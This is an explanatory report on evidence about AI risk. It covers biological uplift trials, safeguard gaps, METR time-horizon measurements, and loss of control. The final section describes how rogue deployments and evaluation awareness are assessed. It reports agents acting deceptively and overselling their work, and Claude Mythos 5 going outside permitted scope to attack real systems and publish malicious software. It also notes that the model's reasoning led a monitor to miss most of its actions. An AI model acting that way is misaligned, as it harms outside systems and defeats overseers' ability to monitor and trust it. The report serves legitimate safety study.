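Laboratory trials are rare, and the early ones were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that such pilots had at most ten participants. Their trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, had 153.

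The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they used harmless material to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had an equipped laboratory, safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but nobody guided them through the tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

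The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Same task, people who kept up attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
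| Estimate for a typical task, all tasks pooled | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial found no significant difference in the main outcome, but so few people finished that the interval for the effect runs from a large reduction to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

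Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The pooled estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data, but the researchers devised that analysis after the trial, and its interval is still consistent with no effect. The estimate is stronger evidence against a very large effect on novices using those models under those conditions.

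The study's conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants worked on separate, partly simplified tasks and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A real attacker would have to do both and complete the whole project, but might also have more than eight weeks or a friend with training.

### Why the two kinds of result differ

The computer study found large uplift and the laboratory trial found little, although both used models from the same period. The results differ partly because experts wrote the questions in the computer study. A precise technical question already contains much of what a novice would have to work out, including what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer or to think of a good follow-up. Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task, and 40% of the group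 never uploaded an image, though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph.

Models also made mistakes. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to rate the models' help lower, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found when they reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the one task in which the group with models did worse than the group without. For this task, participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer, and then carry out the procedure by hand.

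Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several items and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded.

These numbers make it possible to separate planning from handiwork. Let k be the share of people who planned correctly and h the share of those who then succeeded by hand:

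k × h = 29/60 × 12/29 = 48% × 41% = 20%

On the original count, k was 93%, which would make h only 21% and laboratory work by far the bigger obstacle. On the new count, planning and laboratory work were about equally serious obstacles. If a better model had helped all 60 people plan correctly and h had stayed at 41%, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

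Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they cope better with badly written prompts. A null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about 2026 models. Some delay is inherent in the method. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. For most of the trial, the most capable models available to participants predated its start. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the findings as a "snapshot". A finding of large uplift would have stayed relevant for longer, since newer models are unlikely to be less helpful than older ones.

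### Tacit skill and materials

Sceptics of biological uplift argue that information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, and on materials and equipment that no chatbot can supply. The Los Alamos study makes a similar point, that the barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. The Active Site trial offers some support for this view. About 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the central tasks in eight weeks, even in a fully equipped laboratory, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

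Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, add the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit skill as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

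The trial also partly supports the reply. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it. The other evidence is less convincing. Students learn these skills with teachers over several years. The bomber worked in chemistry, and one success doesn't show how many people tried and gave up.

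The figure for degrees is also a reason to consider people with some training, not just novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university-level biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Both laboratory trials described here recruited only novices, so if the review is right, they did not measure the largest effect a model could have.

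Neither side can measure much about access to materials. The Active Site trial supplied them to participants, so it can't show whether difficulty getting them would have stopped anyone, or whether a model would have helped people get them.

### Acting on "we cannot rule it out"

Developers have had to decide on safeguards before anyone could settle this dispute. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary, because improving test results meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would give such help to people with basic scientific training. In describing the protections, Anthropic also acknowledged that the possibility of AI helping individuals obtain and use these weapons was "not yet empirically established".

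A company can reasonably act on that basis if the possible harm is large enough. Let Δp be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe, L the loss from the catastrophe, and C the yearly cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having if

Δp × L > C

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By that estimate, lowering the chance by 0.01 percentage points would be worth billions of dollars a year.

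This approach replaces a claim that is very hard for outsiders to check with an easier one, that the company activated the protections. But "we cannot rule it out" doesn't indicate how much uplift there is, because it would be equally true of a model that helped slightly and one that helped enormously.

Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic wrote that it treats Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In 2025, doubt about whether a model could help people with basic training was enough for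 Anthropic to strengthen its protections, but in 2026, doubt about CB-2 did not lead it to treat Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed that threshold.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also revised the higher threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says in the report that its models may give these groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring others.

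The report also puts numbers on the danger from new weapons in the hands of well-resourced groups. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic gives each group a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade, whether deliberate or accidental. For a single group, the product runs from

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000 to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500

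Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. This is ten times as high as the range for one such group, as would be expected with ten of them.

Outsiders can check the multiplication in Anthropic's risk estimate, but they cannot verify any of the inputs. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental use. He also thinks a group would be much more likely to make an attempt if it expected to succeed, so a more helpful model could raise two of the three factors at once. Anthropic concludes that the biological risk is low but not negligible. Mowshowitz finds this conclusion reasonable for now, but he has doubts about how the company reached it.

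### Outside reviewers and secret tests

SecureBio was involved in almost every stage of this evidence. It built the virology and pathogen tests, its staff worked on the novice study and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, and Jia and colleagues wrote their reply to the sceptics for SecureBio. According to an unofficial profile, *SecureBio*, it helped develop several of the automated tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview. It has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and now works with the company as an outside evaluator. Some of this overlap is hard to avoid because few organisations have the necessary expertise. But if SecureBio has misjudged how test scores relate to real danger, the same mistake could affect several results that seem to confirm one another independently.

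Reviewers who work only from published evidence can still find weaknesses in a risk assessment. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that this finding depends heavily on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. On one automated task, the reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the score may understate its ability. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of Anthropic, can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the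 August report.

Biological tests are also hard for outsiders to repeat, because testers keep the most sensitive material private. A detailed test of dangerous knowledge, with its answers, could itself help someone cause harm. Anthropic lists two uplift trials of its own for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. Without the task materials, an outsider can't repeat either trial, check whether the marking was right, or judge whether the tasks reflect the real danger. Epoch AI found that question sets were the only biological tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because developers disclosed too little about the rest.

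Secrecy also protects the tests. In the novice study, a few participants found questions from two public sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early. The reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose would let developers describe a test's design and results without publishing dangerous content, but readers would still have to trust content they could not see.

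Using harmless material avoids much of this difficulty. Hong and colleagues could describe their tasks, success criteria and results in detail, after an advisory board had weighed the risks of publishing. SecureBio and RAND could then re-examine the participants' records, and they lowered the count of those who had planned correctly from 56 to 29. The count would probably have stayed at 56 if only the original team had had access to the records.

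### Testing the safeguards

Safeguards are easier to test than uplift. An outsider can send a model a request that it should refuse and see whether it refuses, without needing to know whether the answer would have led to a weapon. *BioTIER* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of test. If the outsider finds a way past the safeguard, the developer can confirm the bypass and fix the safeguard. Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that AISI is much better at finding new bypasses than Anthropic's other methods, though he doubts that AISI finds everything an attacker could.

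This evidence is firmer but applies to a narrower claim, and Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to set a precise target for how robust its safeguards should be. In the novice study, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards were weak, because at least one of the tests excluded explicitly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard might have had little to block.

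Testing a filter also can't reveal where the company has left it switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talked with its models and rated them. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check all their messages, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of those, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

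Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low and said that the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely. Outsiders have to rely on the company's search for misuse, which depended on another of its models to recognise dangerous conversations. They also have to rely on the company for information about known attempts at biological misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes these attempts among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but only the company holds the full records.

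Outsiders sometimes find such gaps. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, that access included Claude Mythos Preview without its blocking biological filters.

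## How long a model can work on its own

Loss of control and automated AI research both depend on autonomy, the ability to complete long tasks without human help. An agent that escaped its operators' control would have to recover from its own mistakes, and a model that replaced human researchers would have to keep a project going for days. If outsiders could show that a model loses track of its task after an hour, many of the worrying scenarios would be hard to believe.

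The main outside measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long they would take a skilled person. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, although its name suggests that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model is usually several times faster than a skilled person on the tasks it completes.

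### From human hours to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One short task, choosing which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, or the researchers' estimate if they had no usable times.

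An AI agent then attempts every task several times (METR now uses six runs), and a program scores each attempt. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, β sets how steeply the odds fall each time the task length doubles, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is 50%.

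Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β is 0.6, an illustrative value. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the natural logarithm of the odds, 0.8/0.2, is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore 16 hours halved 2.3 times, or about 3.2 hours. That is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, in line with the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

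On the same curve, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

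### The estimates from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Progress may already have been speeding up, since the doubling time estimated from 2024 models alone was 143 days. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, so the older and newer estimates below are not strictly comparable.

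| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

An increase from 110 minutes to 16 hours is just over three doublings. Under the seven-month trend, that would have taken about two years, but it took about one, or roughly four months per doubling.

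METR's chart on this set of tasks ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR's later figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not a robust measurement because they depended too much on how it counted cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

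### Running out of long tasks

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

The main problem is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours and reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

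Little evidence separates high estimates. As a rough calculation, if all 31 long tasks took people exactly eight hours and the slope stayed at 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be expected to solve about 20 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 24. With a difference of only about four tasks, a few that were broken or unusually easy could make the horizon appear to double, or hide a doubling.

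Small statistical choices also matter more in this range. In March 2026, METR (2026) said it had corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

METR could write longer tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours of skilled work. The 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the two sets that contained the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so each usable time took about two attempts. At that rate, getting two usable times for a 30-hour task would require about 120 hours. Thirty such tasks would require 3,600 hours, more than the whole original study. Estimating the times would take less work, but any errors would make the horizon less accurate.

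Cotra's forecasts show how fast this happened. In January 2026 she expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By March, after seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours and doubted that her colleagues at METR could make similar new tasks quickly enough to measure it.

### How much depends on the human times

Even where there are plenty of tasks, estimates of how long they take people are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with this uncertainty included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

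The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. METR may have used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

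Equal multiples on METR's scale may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, where METR has plenty of data, difficulty hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which METR did not assume when fitting its curves. But there could be another flat stretch among tasks of 50 or 100 hours, where METR has had no data.

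### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score. METR therefore rejects reading its chart as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes that forecast as the message, stated or implied, of many posts that share the chart. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project.

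Kwa and colleagues tested models on real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these repairs as the staff who maintained the software. The models did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the staff's times. The same repair could therefore count as a one-hour task or a full day's work, depending on whose time METR used.

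Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. This is fairly good evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy tasks, though even METR's messier tasks may be tidy compared with ordinary work.

Developers' internal data suggest that the gap is wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from other benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

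His comparison casts more doubt on the extrapolations than on METR's measurements, which stopped being reliable at much lower values. Some of the gap may also arise because the companies based task lengths on staff who knew the work well. If so, the 5-to-18-fold difference that METR found could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The internal tasks are arguably closer to what outsiders want to know about, but outsiders cannot rerun them.

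### Which tasks, and who marks them

Critics also object that the result depends on which tasks METR included. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a handful of longer tasks can raise a model's horizon considerably, whether the model solves them through skill, luck or training that happened to resemble them. METR largely accepts that the result depends on the tasks. In its March note, METR (2026) called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical choice. It replies that the published intervals already allow for this, which is one reason they are so wide.

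The intervals account for chance variation between similar sets of software tasks, but they can't show how a model would do at a different kind of work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The growth rate can also differ. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's tasks.

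The objection about automatic scoring is harder to answer. A program scores METR's original tasks, and developers can use the same kind of check to train models by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's follow-up work supports this concern, since models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

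In its November update, METR tried to measure some of this harder work by asking models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then graded. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

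These tasks test something closer to the judgement that research requires, but their results are harder to check than those of the original measure. Outsiders with the code can rerun an automatic scorer, but if they doubt a METR researcher's opinion of a test design, they can only ask another expert. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Floors, rankings and ceilings

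For the strongest models, a time horizon is now most useful as a lower bound. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so METR has good evidence that the model could complete about half of the software tasks of that length in a set like METR's. This casts doubt on any safety argument that assumes models cannot do a day's work unsupervised. It is weaker evidence that the model could work reliably for a day, because about half of its attempts would fail.

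Outsiders can also rank models, even when the intervals around their horizons overlap almost completely, as they do for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon, so comparing two models on the same tasks is more reliable than either figure alone. Both models must be tested under the same rules on cheating and with similar computing budgets, and the comparison stops working once both solve nearly everything. The ranking also covers only the models METR chose to measure. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May it had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

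The upper end of an interval is much less informative. For Claude Mythos Preview it is 55 hours, almost twice the length of the longest task in the set, so it depends on the curve keeping its shape at task lengths for which METR has no results. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Even a well-measured ceiling might not limit what models could do together. Cotra points out that people can rarely split an hour of debugging but routinely split a month-long project. If agents could dependably complete 80-hour tasks, some might plan a much larger project and hand the parts to others. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly could take two months, but she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. A colleague of hers has proposed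 measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need. Under that measure, a project would count as long only if adding people could not shorten it.

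## Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it. In a mild case, a few agents might use a company's computers for an afternoon before anyone noticed. In the worst case, nobody could shut them down. METR's Frontier Risk Report focuses on rogue deployments, in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also considers how robust they could be, meaning how well they could withstand a company's security and monitoring.

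METR sorts the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A rogue deployment needs all three, so a developer can argue for safety by showing that one of them is missing.

Testers can study means much as they study hacking or programming ability. They give a model a task, such as taking over a practice network or working for hours without help, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Motive is harder to test because it concerns what a model would do in circumstances that testers may be unable to stage. Evidence of motive comes from the model's behavior in tests, its written reasoning, its training records and incidents in real use. Opportunity depends on which agents can reach which systems within the company, what the monitors cover and how quickly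 staff respond to an alarm. To assess it, an outsider has to read internal documents, interview staff and get permission to attack the monitors.

### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's assessment, published in May, covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write as they work. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress. METR also ran its own tests of internal and public models. It assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

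METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. On hard tasks, agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively, which makes it more plausible that they might start an unauthorised deployment. But their judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human experts, so they might well have made mistakes that exposed them. *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours podcast discussion of the findings, describes this mix of abilities as "brilliant idiots in data centres". As for opportunity, outside researchers spent weeks stress-testing parts of Anthropic's monitoring, and later OpenAI's, and found new weaknesses in both.

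METR established, with inside evidence, that nobody could safely assume the agents were unable to start a rogue deployment. It did not report one under way, and "plausibly" is a weaker claim than "probably". Its more reassuring finding, that the agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, depends on things they failed to do, so it has the usual weaknesses of a negative result. METR also expected that finding to go out of date, because it thought the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

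### Why motive is hardest to establish

If training has taught an agent to pursue a passing grade above all else, the agent has a motive to break the rules whenever that looks like the way to pass. A motive in this sense does not require a hidden plan or hostility to people.

Even a rare tendency of this kind could matter, because developers run so many agents. A tester would need about 30,000 runs without a harmful act to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs includes one. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer that launched 30,000 agents would still expect three to misbehave.

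The runs would also have to include the combinations of circumstances that bring out the tendency, and nobody can list all of these in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it attacked real systems during a security exercise. The company had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

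Ordinary use gives evidence from situations that nobody designed as a test. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports problems such as models overselling their work on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Its author accepts that such problems are more common and more visible in this kind of use than they are for most people. Overselling falls far short of escaping human control, but it does suggest that training has not fully produced the behaviour developers want, even in the products they sell.

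### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can weaken evidence about propensity (what a model tends to do) more than evidence about capability (what it can do), because solving a hard problem demonstrates the capability whether or not the model recognised the test. A propensity test is informative only if the model behaves roughly as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises the test may behave well for that reason alone, and the tester may never find out, because the recognition may not appear in the model's written reasoning.

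Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a harmful act. Taken at face value, this means its true rate of harmful acts is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. But if the model recognised 90% of the runs as tests and would never misbehave in those, only the other 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the upper limit on its rate of harmful acts in that situation rises to about 10%. If it recognised every run as a test, the results set no upper limit on that rate.

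Models do reason about tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "metagaming", in which models explicitly reason about how they will be graded in training or a test. Anthropic found that being watched had a small effect on Claude Mythos 5's answers. When Anthropic interrupted a copy of the model in the middle of an attack and asked whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question promised that no operator would read the reply. In its March review of Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also raised evaluation awareness as a weakness.

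Models can behave worse, as well as better, when they believe a situation is a test. Anthropic built a simulated security exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the models had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. They might behave better in a real situation, or worse if they mistook it for a simulation, so these percentages can't be read directly as real-world rates.

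In one of Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real system for a simulated one. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, its reasoning mostly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. It could apparently recognise a real system when it looked at each result alone, but not when it was deep in a task that the evidence gave it reason to abandon.

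One response to evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic tried this by editing the transcript of the incident and rerunning the model from the moment before it committed to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. Yet it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when a message explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

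For this model, at least, moderate doubt about whether it was in a test seems to have had little effect on its behaviour. That somewhat weakens the argument from evaluation awareness, because a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on its stated belief will act much the same in a test it recognises. But the unambiguous message did change this model's behaviour, so realism still matters at the extreme. Fully realistic tests are also hard to build. A language model writes the messages from the simulated people in Anthropic's exercises, and Anthropic notes that they may read that way.

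A second approach is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) relied on such reasoning when it stated that Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

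Reasoning can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors, another AI model that reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing. Reasoning is also less informative if the developer graded it during training. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that some training had exposed reasoning to this kind of pressure, and Mowshowitz describes the extent as "quite a lot".

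The remaining approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic used tools that turn this activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. The descriptions gave weak evidence that some of Claude Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. But the tools can produce made-up details, and Anthropic trusts them less than written reasoning and follow-up questions. Outside testers also rarely get the white-box access these tools require.

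Rerunning edited transcripts may be the most useful of these methods for an outsider. It doesn't depend on the model giving an honest account of itself, and it needs only the transcripts and permission to query the model. But the tester has to start from a situation in which something has gone wrong, or nearly has.

### One rating and its reviewers

Anthropic has published several ratings of the risk from misaligned models, and METR has reviewed three of the reports behind them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that a model's misaligned autonomous actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that this rating covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, used inside or outside the company, and future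 models within a specified scope. All the evidence METR had for that review came from Anthropic.

In its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and its preliminary results from several unreleased tests. METR hadn't collected the time-horizon evidence for the review, but that evidence informed the reviewers' impressions of what Anthropic's recent models could do and how readily they cheated.

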